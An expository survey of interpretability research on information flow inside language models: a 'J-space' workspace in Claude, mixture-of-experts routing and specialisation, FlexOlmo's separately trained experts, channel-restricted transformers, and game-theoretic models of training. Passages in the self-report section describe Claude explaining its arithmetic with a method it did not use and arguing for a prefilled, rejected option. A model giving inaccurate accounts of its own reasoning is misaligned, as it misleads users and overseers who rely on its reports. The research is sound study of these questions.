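Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 is well above the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, but that several vectors may describe one idea. Tests with word lists support the idea that vectors overlap in this way. When the model read unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 lens tokens somewhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list of 80 words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items,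 including words the model had not yet read. The J-space probably held the category rather than a record of each word. When a list switched from animals to colours, the colours displaced the animals within a few words.

### How widely components read it

A workspace must also be easy for many components to read. Gurnee and colleagues first tested this in the MLP layers. They gave a layer a single direction of length 1 as input, measured the size of its output, and divided that by the typical output size for a random direction. The ratio rose to about 10 within the band for J-lens vectors, but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write.

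A large response from the whole layer could come from a few neurons, so they also looked at neurons one by one. They took directions from a learned dictionary of features, sorted them by how closely they align with the J-space, and split them into six equal groups. For each neuron, they then found which group contained the direction that best matched what the neuron reads. By chance, each group would hold the best match for about 17% of neurons. Early in the band, the group closest to the J-space held the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the furthest group for 6%. Like Wang's map of channels, these measurements come mainly from the weights, but they compare kinds of content rather than pairs of components.

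Gurnee and colleagues also scored the attention heads in the band by how strongly they pass on J-lens vectors and how well they preserve each vector's identity. They called the top 1% on both measures broadcast heads. They then compared the effect of disabling these heads with that of disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

For one of the comparisons, experimenters told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity and asked it to name the thought. While the model processed the question, they added the J-lens vector of a word, such as "lightning", to the stream. The model often named the word when it had to answer, without producing it anywhere else.

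| Measurement | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Share of positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model names an injected concept | falls from 0.54 to 0.09 | does not fall |

Disabling the broadcast heads damaged the model's reports much more than its ordinary predictions. This is good evidence that a few heads relay J-space content to the components that produce the reports, but weaker evidence that most components read it. Queries and keys aligned with J-lens vectors less strongly than values and outputs did, so heads seem to carry J-space content more than they use it to decide where to attend.

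The lens also selects directions by how much they affect the model's later output. Directions that later layers barely respond to would seldom be selected, so the selection probably explains some of the tenfold response in MLP layers. The dictionary features offer a partial check, because a different method finds them. Among these features, the ones closest to the J-space also drew the strongest response, and in the early part of the band that response was stronger than the response to the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the model's workspace.

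The J-space broadcasts in only one direction, unlike the workspace in the theory. In the brain, loops of connections return workspace content to the processors that supplied it and keep it active. In a transformer, the components in the first third of the model receive nothing that the band writes during the same pass. Dehaene and Naccache regard the near absence of such loops as a key difference.

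Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much more if it had to answer immediately than if it could write out its steps. Every layer can read the text a model has written, which makes that text the model's widest broadcast.

### The same fact, used by different circuits

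In global workspace theory, routine processing does not need the workspace, so broadcast content should matter for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues first tested which part of a concept's representation a model uses to report the concept. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a vector for each concept, they took the stream's average response to a request to talk about that concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a part built from 16 J-lens vectors, the J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the variance.

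The experimenters then replaced the concept the model had chosen with one outside its ten most likely answers, using only one part of the vector at a time and scaling both parts to the same size. The substitute reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space part and in 5% when they used the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-lens amounts at their normal values, so the small effect of the remainder had passed through the J-space.

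The lens finds directions that lead to words, so it isn't surprising that they determine which word the model names. Two-hop questions are a harder test because the intermediate step never appears in the output. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept switched the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest switched it in 28%, or in 6% when the J-lens amounts were held fixed. The J-space part again accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance.

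A broadcast representation should also serve many purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the stream, that single swap changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four questions for each category. The swap produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The failures were concentrated where the lens had found little of the original concept. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match. Common access is therefore well established for countries but not for every kind of content.

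Two further experiments compared tasks that depend on the same fact. In one, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question. In the other, the model read a text with lines of similar length. To continue such a text, it must count characters to know where to break each line. The experimenters changed any count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties.

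| Task | Does the fact appear in the J-space? | Does the exchange change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | Yes, from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No, the model keeps writing Spanish |
| Detect whether the passage changes language | Yes | No |
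| State the number of characters in a line | Yes, at some positions | Yes, for example from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at the most positions | Yes, from F to S |
| Continue the text and break the line | Almost never | No |

These results come from eight passages for language and eleven for line length. They show that a fact can be in the J-space without the model using it from there. The name of the language appeared about equally often in all four language tasks, but only two of the tasks depended on it. The character count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

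Removing the most active J-lens vectors similarly impaired some tasks and not others, across a wider range of tasks. The model still answered multiple-choice questions, classified sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its nearly perfect accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero when the experimenters removed the vectors over the widest range of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model needs the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to a circuit that only the current context determines. They cannot yet predict whether a new task will need it.

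### Less widely read does not mean unreadable

The experiments suggest that components can read some content outside the J-space, so being outside it does not make content private to the circuits that use it. When a question asks about the length of a line, the count appears in the J-space, so some component must be able to read the count from elsewhere in the stream and write it there. Swapping content outside the J-space also changed 28% of the answers to two-hop questions, mostly by way of the J-space, so later components must have read that content and passed it on.

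The measurements show that components respond much more strongly to J-space content than to other content, but not that any particular component is blocked from the rest. An MLP layer responds to the output of a typical neuron about as much as to a random direction. That response is weak but not zero, and most heads also pick up a little of any signal.

Swapping Spanish for French creates a stream that no ordinary text would produce, in which most of the vector still indicates Spanish but the J-lens vectors indicate French. What a component knows depends on which texts count as possible. In ordinary texts the two sources agree, so a component can know that the passage is in Spanish by reading either the J-space alone or the other signs of the language alone. The swap therefore shows which source each circuit uses, but not that one circuit knows the language and another doesn't.

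The line length comes closer to a real asymmetry. When nothing in the prompt asks for the count, a component that could read only J-lens vectors would have almost no usable information about whether the line has 40 characters or 46. The circuits that break the line must have that information in some form. This is private information in the thin sense, at least relative to components that read only those vectors. But the asymmetry lasts only until a question makes the model bring the count into the J-space. The line-breaking circuits cannot prevent this, and they lose nothing when it happens.

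Global workspace theory assumes that specialised processors are isolated from one another, and broadcast matters because it overcomes that isolation. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of isolated modules with specific functions. Dehaene and Naccache note that the architecture starts with no division between modules and a workspace, and that a distinction emerges during training. The existing evidence therefore supports the theory's claim about broadcast better than its claim about isolation, which bears most directly on private information.

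Many components may still read a concept that the lens misses. Each J-lens vector stands for a single token, so a concept that needs several tokens may not show up clearly. For "photosynthesis", the lens finds only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built another lens that covers longer words. It found such concepts more reliably, but it has other weaknesses, such as sometimes jumping ahead to the final answer. The J-lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. If the stream contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the lens doesn't show whether the model has connected them. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader.

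The main results come from Claude models, which Anthropic's researchers studied with access that outsiders do not have. Anthropic invited the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, who had discussed drafts with the researchers and suggested some of the tests. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic announced that it had released code for the core methods and that the platform Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on models with public weights, so outsiders can test whether other models have a similar structure. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the J-space changes with model size or how early in training it appears. They did find it in a model trained only to predict text, so it does not require the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

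### All-or-nothing entry

In the brain, content enters the workspace suddenly. Dehaene and Naccache describe activity jumping to a sustained state across much of the cortex about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness. They call this ignition. Activity from a weaker stimulus stays local and fades. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different occasions.

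Sudden entry also affects what two readers know in common. Components with slightly different read-outs can come close to common knowledge of an on-or-off feature, but not of whether a graded feature is above a threshold. A workspace with all-or-nothing contents would therefore bring its readers much closer to common knowledge than one with graded contents, even if both held the same amount of information.

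Dehaene and Naccache's first draft listed ignition as something still to demonstrate, and they proposed tests with stimuli of graded strength. A later version of the work by Gurnee and colleagues includes an experiment of this kind. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

mixture = (1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

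They varied α from 0 to 1 in 40 sentences with 16 pairs of countries, and measured how far the stream had moved from its value for B towards its value for A. In the early layers, the stream moved gradually as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other. For the mixtures that were most ambiguous on average, the J-space part of the stream had settled near one country in most sentences by about halfway through the model, while the rest of the stream was often still between the two.

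These results point to all-or-nothing entry into the J-space, but the rest of the stream becomes nearly as sharp a little later. Competition for space is also weaker than the theory suggests. When the model was asked to keep two concepts in mind while copying a sentence, both appeared among the top lens tokens at the same position about as often as expected by chance. But a concept and the result of a sum shared a position less often than expected, at a rate of 0.09 against 0.29 by chance. Gurnee and colleagues consider it unclear whether this competition resembles ignition in the brain.

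Dehaene and Naccache also point out that contents in the workspace can vary in intensity, and that Claude's representations of emotions vary continuously. Two components might therefore come close to common knowledge that a concept is present, but not that its strength exceeds some level.

### What a model can report about itself

A model's account of its own workings also depends on what information the components producing that account can read. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examined how a model adds numbers. When asked how it reached an answer, the model described a method that had little to do with the one it had used. The features it used to add include one that responds when a sum ends in 95, and another that responds when both numbers fall within certain ranges and writes a rough value for their sum.

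The J-space experiments suggest how this mismatch could arise. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. So later circuits read these intermediate results from the J-space and calculate with them. But exchanging the J-lens vectors of 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which indicates that the first addition took place outside the J-space.

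If the model's reports draw on the J-space, the components that produce them would receive the result, 21, but little information about how earlier components computed it. The model's explanation of the addition would then have to draw on something else, perhaps descriptions of addition in its training data. This account fits both sets of findings, but neither tests it directly. Dehaene and Naccache caution that the evidence for such a gap in the J-space is still thin. They compare the gap to visual illusions, which can distort what people see and report without distorting how they reach for the object.

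A model's reply can also omit content that many of its components can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began the model's reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" rose in the lens immediately after the rejected option, much more strongly than when the reply began with the preferred one. In 88% of these cases, the model still argued for the rejected option and never returned to the one it had preferred.

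## Do experts and learned routing hold information that other parts lack?

Every component discussed so far runs on every token, so the information it lacks depends only on what it reads and when. In a mixture-of-experts model, some components don't run on a given token. The model replaces the MLP in a layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. For example, DeepSeek-R1 runs only 8 of the 256 experts available to its router in each such layer, according to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025).

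### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. It multiplies each row by the stream vector x at the current position, which gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights g(i). It then runs the chosen experts on x and adds up their weighted outputs. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the result as

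y = the sum over chosen experts i of g(i) × E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The layer adds y to the stream, just as an ordinary MLP layer adds its output.

Suppose there are four experts, the router picks two, and the stream at this position is (3, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight | Expert's output | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0) | 2.1 | 0.75 | (0, 4) | (0, 3) |
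| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.25 | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | nothing |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 | 0 | not computed | nothing |

The weights here come from a softmax over the two winning scores. Together the two experts add (0.5, 3), so the next layer starts from (3.5, 4).

Without correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing term to the loss to spread tokens more evenly across the experts, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp*.

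### What the experts in one layer lack

Expert 3 never processes this token. Its partition separates only the texts that send the token to it, and all other texts fall into one group because expert 3 computes nothing for the token in any of them. The vector (3, 1) stays in the stream for later layers, but expert 3 cannot process this token later in the pass. It may run on a later token, to which attention heads in earlier layers have carried some of the same information.

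Experts 1 and 2 run in parallel, and neither receives the other's output. Neither receives its own routing weight, because the layer applies the weights afterwards. In the strict sense, neither expert's output is private information, since both outputs depend only on the vector that both experts receive. But expert 1 may have little usable information about what expert 2 computes. This separation lasts until the next layer, which receives both contributions, but only as a sum.

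An expert's learned information is in its weights, while the residual stream carries only outputs. Adding an expert's outputs to the stream therefore does not remove the information asymmetry between that expert and other components. The asymmetry lasts as long as the weights stay the same.

### What the router has to guess

The router computes its scores before any expert in the layer has run, so it has to predict from the token's vector which experts will help. If it selects expert 2 over expert 3, expert 3 might have produced a more useful output, but the model can't compare the two because the layer never computed expert 3's output.

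The router also reads little of the vector. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer, so its router reads at most 32 directions of a vector with thousands of dimensions. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that the router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and therefore similar experts. Very different vectors can also get similar scores.

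A direction that raises every expert's score by the same amount does not affect which experts the router selects. Under simplified assumptions, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that load balancing pushes the router to give every direction shared by all tokens this uniform effect. Otherwise the shared direction would send every token to the same experts. In gpt-oss-20b, token vectors grow more alike in deeper layers, and the router suppresses the shared direction. The effect did not appear in two models that balance their experts without an extra loss term. Load balancing can thus make the router insensitive to a direction that the selected experts may use.

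### Cooperative and competitive training

The router can learn which experts are good at what only from training results. An early study of this problem, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), compared several error functions. In the two formulas below, d is the desired output, o(i) is the output of expert i, and p(i) is the weight the router gives expert i.

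cooperative error = ‖d − the sum over i of p(i) × o(i)‖²

competitive error = the sum over i of p(i) × ‖d − o(i)‖²

The cooperative version compares the target with the blend of all the experts' outputs, while the competitive version compares it with each output separately, as if the router picked one expert at random with probabilities p(i).

Suppose the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts produce 8 and 12. The blend is 10, so the cooperative error is zero and cooperative training changes neither expert. The competitive error is 4, and competitive training moves both outputs towards 10. If the second expert's output rises to 14, the blend becomes 11, which is too high, so cooperative training lowers the first expert's output even though 8 was already too low. Competitive training still raises it from 8 towards 10, at the same rate as before.

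Under the cooperative error, the right change to one expert depends on what the others produce. An expert does not receive the others' outputs when it runs, but the gradient that updates it reflects them. Under the competitive error, the other experts affect an expert's update only through the router's weights, which can change the update's size but not its direction.

The competitive error also trains the router. For each case, the router learns to give more weight to experts whose error is below the weighted average and less to those whose error is above it. If two equally weighted experts have squared errors of 1 and 9, the average is 5, so the router shifts weight towards the first.

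One problem remains early in training, when all the experts are poor. If one expert misses by 2 and the other by 4, the plain competitive error changes the worse one twice as fast. Jacobs and colleagues therefore used a third function in their experiments:

error = −log of the sum over i of p(i) × exp(−½ ‖d − o(i)‖²)

With the same misses and equal weights, this function multiplies the better expert's update by 0.998 and the worse expert's by 0.002. So an expert that starts out slightly better at some kind of case gets most of the training on that kind.

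"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" reports a test on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error in about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size took 2,200 to 2,400. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In one run, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, two others separated the other pair, and the remaining experts had weights of practically zero. Each active expert's weights encoded a boundary that the experts for the other pair lacked.

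Unlike this setup, modern layers add the outputs of several experts and train on the result, which is closer to the cooperative error. They also run only the chosen experts, whereas the 1991 method ran every expert on every case and could compare all their errors. If a router underrates an expert, it sends that expert few tokens, and training then produces little evidence that the estimate is too low. Load balancing partly corrects for this.

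### How far do experts specialise?

An expert's weights hold information that the other experts lack only if the experts have learned different things. Recent studies find little specialization by topic, such as one expert for law and another for biology.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU into nine domains and listed, for three models, the experts with the highest average routing weight in each domain. They measured the overlap between two domains by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list. The overall average was about 0.87 in each model. For comparison, two lists of eight experts with seven in common would score 0.78. The researchers call the shared group a "standing committee" and find that it handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less active experts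 supply domain knowledge.

This probably understates how much routing varies. Wang, Xu and colleagues by default measured routing at the last token of each question, where a model is about to answer whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing at this stage can be unrepresentative. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from a difficult exam and an encyclopedia passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model read them, but the patterns diverged once it began to write an answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially when the text included the model's answer.

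Lasy and colleagues looked for narrower specialisms. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a stream vector into learned features, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They grouped these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it served a single topic, and into about 16.6 if routing were unrelated to meaning. The actual average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the open model OLMoE. So an expert serves many unrelated kinds of text, though somewhat fewer than it would by chance.

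They offer two explanations. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert, as in superposition. Load balancing may also contribute, because a small training batch contains few topics, and spreading the load evenly forces the router to split each topic across experts.

Herbst and colleagues also studied OLMoE and found a clearer pattern. They describe experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert, based on the 20 passages where that expert added most to the stream. A second model then used the label to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1 on this test. The researchers also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 experts. The matching expert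 was usually among the top eight contributors to the expected word. For sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it at all in 80% of cases.

The two accounts may be compatible, because the labels describe an expert when its effect is greatest, while the 20 features describe everything that tends to activate it. An expert could have a clearly defined role at those times and process an unrelated mix of other tokens the rest of the time.

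Specialisation by language is easier to detect. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the average routing weight that each expert received on Hebrew and on English. The difference exceeded a small threshold for 56.2% of experts in a Qwen model and about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) disabled many combinations of experts in Mixtral-8x7B and also found that some experts specialise in particular languages. This evidence is stronger because it measures what the output loses without an expert, rather than how much weight the router gives it.

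Token type also explains part of the pattern, but context can override it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" shared only about 14% of their experts in the first two layers examined. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared "apple" in everyday text and in code on gpt-oss-20b, and found that the experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

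Their largest comparison used solutions that 60 models wrote for 30 competition mathematics problems. They fed these texts to three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts each one used most. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of those experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to two different problems. Style and phrasing seem to affect routing as much as the mathematics does.

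These studies support the view that different experts process different inputs. They give weaker evidence that experts store different information, because an expert that the router seldom picks for Hebrew might still handle Hebrew well.

Routing can also reveal information. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 8 experts from 256, so one layer's choice can convey up to 48 bits, nearly three times as much as a single Llama 3.1 token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research that treats expert choices as a leak that could let an outsider learn what a user typed.

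### Experts trained on data that others never see

In an ordinary mixture, all the experts train together and any specialisation is a by-product. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains experts on separate datasets. It is meant for organisations such as hospitals and financial firms, which hold useful text that they may not share.

Each data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. They copy its MLP layers to make a new expert and train the copy on their own data alongside the original, keeping the original and the attention layers frozen. They also train a router row for the new expert, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of their documents. Anyone can then combine the experts by stacking their router rows into one matrix, without pooling the data.

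The router has less information about the experts here than in an ordinary mixture. Each new row was trained only against the public expert's row, so training never compares the maths expert with the code expert. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues subtract a constant from each new expert's score to compensate, and they can also tune the router on public text that resembles the private data.

The table gives scores for a version with three private sets, on two benchmarks for mathematics, four for coding, and 24 tasks overall.

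| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Trained further on the maths set only | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Trained further on the code set only | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Trained further on educational text only | 13.1 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| FlexOlmo, all experts combined | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture trained on all the data together | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

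This is more direct evidence of separately held knowledge than any routing statistic. The code-trained model does worse on mathematics than the public one, so its weights do not contain what the maths-trained model learned. But training on separate data does not guarantee separate abilities, since the maths-trained model scored 18.1 on coding without the code set. Keeping the data apart also has a drawback, as the last two rows show.

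Holding the knowledge is not enough for the model to use it. When the owners trained their experts without the frozen public expert as a common reference, the experts drifted apart, and the combined model scored 19.3 on mathematics instead of 51.5. (Both figures are for versions without the extra router tuning.)

An owner can later withdraw by removing their expert. No other expert's weights depend on the owner's data, so nothing learned from it remains. When the researchers removed the news expert from a larger version with seven private sets, scores on news writing fell and other scores hardly changed.

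Sharing an expert's weights reveals a little of its training data. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths set and counted how often at least one of ten continuations nearly reproduced the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, 1.6% for a model trained further on the maths set, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the maths expert. They recommend that owners of sensitive data add formal privacy protection during training.

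FlexOlmo comes closest so far to private information in the full game-theoretic sense, but the data owners hold that information, not the experts. A hospital knows what is in its records, can decide whether to contribute an expert, and may lose something if the records leak. An expert returns whatever its weights compute whenever the router selects it. The experiment only simulates the owners, because the researchers assembled all seven datasets themselves.

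### Attention as routing between positions

A mixture-of-experts router selects the computation applied to each token. An attention head also acts as a router, selecting which earlier tokens' information reaches the current one. Both select without using all the information that the selection will deliver. The head scores a position by its key but copies its value, so a position can get a high weight even if its value is useless.

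Attention is a softer kind of routing, because the softmax gives every position some weight. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying the scores by 16 gives the first position practically all the weight, so the head receives almost nothing from the others. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, applied this scaling to small trained language models. The loss rose by 16% to 27% depending on the design, but the models still produced sensible text. Those heads seem to rely mostly on selecting a few positions and less on finely blending many.

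An attention head that puts almost no weight on a position lacks the information there, much as an unselected expert lacks the token. But other heads and later layers can still read that position.

### Splitting the stream into channels

In a standard transformer, learned weights can make one component nearly insensitive to another's output, but every later layer still has access to the whole residual stream. Kerce and Fox built a model that removes some of that access. It keeps two vectors at each position, the token stream and the context stream. Attention heads write only to the token stream, and MLP layers write only to the context stream. Queries, keys and MLP layers read the sum of both, but the heads' values come from the token stream alone. So an MLP layer's result can influence where a later head attends, but no head can copy that result to another position.

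They also divided each stream into one channel per head and varied how much the channels could mix. In the strictest version, a head's values and outputs stay in its own channel, and each part of the MLP layer works on only one channel. Queries and keys are still computed from every channel, so the heads are not fully isolated. An intermediate version lets heads exchange content, scaled by one learned number for each pair.

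| Mixing between channels | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in a standard transformer | 2.42 | none |
| One number per pair of heads | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| No mixing in attention values and outputs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| No mixing there or in the MLP layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

All four versions in this table keep the token and context streams apart. In another comparison, keeping them apart was alone enough to raise the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, about 3%. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average under the strictest mixing rule.

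Restricting the channels also concentrated skills in particular heads. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun or similar phrase refers to. One head in the model with separate attention channels did so 48.3% of the time, while the heads in the unrestricted model each did so 25–30% of the time.

For the paths it blocks, this design creates a stronger asymmetry than any found in the weights of ordinary models. Gradient descent cannot connect a head's values to the context stream, because the model has no weights between them. The designers imposed this barrier, and it made prediction worse in these experiments. Kerce and Fox tested models of under 30 million parameters on school materials, and they warn that prediction could suffer more in larger models trained on varied text.

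## Is a network trained on one loss a game between its parts?

Unlike the data owners in FlexOlmo, an expert in a network does not decide whether to share its information. However, researchers have modelled the layers and neurons of ordinary networks as players in games and proved theorems about the equilibria. If the components really have the interests these models assign them, differences in their inputs could matter strategically as well as computationally.

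### What a game needs

A game has players, actions available to each player, information each player has when acting, and payoffs that depend on everyone's actions. A network's weights stay fixed while it processes a text and change during training, so we find different elements of a game in each period.

| Ingredient | While the network processes a text | While the network trains |
|---|---|---|
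| Players | Any components the modeller picks | Any sets of weights the modeller picks |
| Actions | Outputs, which follow from the weights and the read-out | Changes to the weights |
| Information | The read-out | Whatever the update rule uses, usually a gradient |
| Payoffs | None | The loss |

At run time, an attention head resembles a player in one respect: it turns information into an action by a fixed rule. But game theory explains a strategy by comparing its payoff with the payoffs of the alternatives, and a forward pass contains no alternatives and no measure of how good the output is. Game theory could describe the head's behaviour, but it would add nothing to an explanation based on the weights.

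Training is the more promising place to look for a game, because the weights could move in many directions and the loss ranks these alternatives. But one program computes all the updates, so calling sets of weights "players" is a way of dividing up that program's work. In training, "information" refers to what the update rule for a component's weights depends on, rather than to what the component reads from the residual stream.

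### Layers as players

Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2021), in *Dynamic Game Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, model training as a dynamic game, meaning one that unfolds in stages. The stages are the successive depths of the network, and the players are the layers that sit side by side at each depth. The action of player n at stage t is to set the weights θ(t, n) of its layer there. All the actions at a stage together turn the current activations x(t) into the next ones, x(t+1). Player n wants to minimise

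L(n) = φ(x(T)) + the sum over stages t of ℓ(t, n)

Here x(T) is the network's final state and φ is its prediction error, which is the same for every player when all layers serve one task. The term ℓ(t, n) is weight decay, a penalty on the size of the layer's own weights. The players therefore have almost the same objective, differing only in this penalty.

A set of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own actions. The equilibrium depends on the information structure, and Liu and colleagues compare three such structures.

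| Information structure | What a layer's choice of weights can depend on | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The network's input, x(0) | Fixed weights for each layer |
| Feedback | All activations up to the layer's own depth | A rule that adjusts each layer's weights to those activations |
| Cooperative feedback | The same activations, plus the other players' strategies | Rules that minimise the sum of all the players' costs |

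Liu and colleagues' main theoretical result is that standard optimisers match the open-loop equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each layer minimises a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which adds its weight decay to the effect of its output on the final error. Calculating this effect requires a vector of how much a small change in each activation would alter the error. They prove that backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, passes exactly this vector backwards through the network. Repeated small steps that reduce the Hamiltonian therefore reproduce stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. Rescaling the steps in two other ways gives the optimisers RMSprop and Gauss-Newton. The result concerns the direction of each step, so it does not show that a training run reaches an equilibrium.

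A small example shows what the richer structures add. Suppose two parallel layers have one weight each, u and v, and the network's output is u + v. The target is 10, and each layer's loss is the squared error plus the square of its own weight. Both weights start at 0, and each update jumps to the value that looks best. If each update treats the other weight as fixed, both weights move to 5, and each layer's loss is 0 + 25 = 25. The cooperative update accounts for the other weight moving too and sets both weights to 4, so the output is 8 and each layer's loss is 4 + 16 = 20.

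Liu and colleagues tested this idea on a network for recognising handwritten digits, in which pairs of parallel layers shared the same input and output. When they ran one optimiser, EKFAC, with different information structures, training tended to go better with more information. They also compared their own optimiser, which uses the richer structures, with five existing ones on seven combinations of image dataset and architecture. It beat the best of the five in six cases, by 0.02 to 0.28 percentage points, and fell 0.01 points short in the other. The advantage was clearer with very large training steps, where ordinary gradient descent had difficulty training stably.

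The game also depends on how the modeller sets it up. A plain chain of layers has only one layer, and so only one player, at each depth. Liu and colleagues therefore split each layer's weights into several parts that add up to the original, and treat each part as a fictitious player. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the network reached 60% accuracy after 3,620 steps with one player, 2,970 with two, 2,980 with four and 5,830 with six. In networks with shortcuts that skip layers, the modeller can also assign a shortcut to different depths, which gives different games and different updates for the same network. These choices don't affect standard optimisers. The list of players is therefore partly a tuning decision, which makes it hard to treat the players as parties whose interests exist independently of the model.

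### Neurons as players with the network's loss

Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, treats each neuron as a player whose actions are its incoming weights. In a network without nonlinear functions, and with squared error as the loss, a neuron's loss has a simple form:

loss = s² × (the neuron's output − r)²

Here s is how strongly the network's output responds to this neuron, and r is the target minus what the rest of the network supplies. If the target is 10, the other paths supply 6 and s is 2, the neuron's best output is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in that one neuron's weights, but not in all the weights at once.

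The ReLU complicates this, because a neuron whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero and receives no error signal. Balduzzi calls such a neuron inactive and counts no loss or learning for it in that round. He measures learning by regret, the difference between a player's actual loss and the loss it would have had with the best fixed action in hindsight. If every neuron's average regret over its active rounds shrinks to zero, the weights converge to a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero or does not exist. With gradient descent, the bound on a neuron's average regret shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in which it is active. The proof assumes the weights stay within a bounded region.

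Every active neuron in this game has the same loss as the whole network. Game theorists call this a potential game because all the players' losses arise from a single function, here the training loss. The equilibrium therefore explains how separate updates can add up to progress for the network, rather than how players with conflicting interests reach a compromise.

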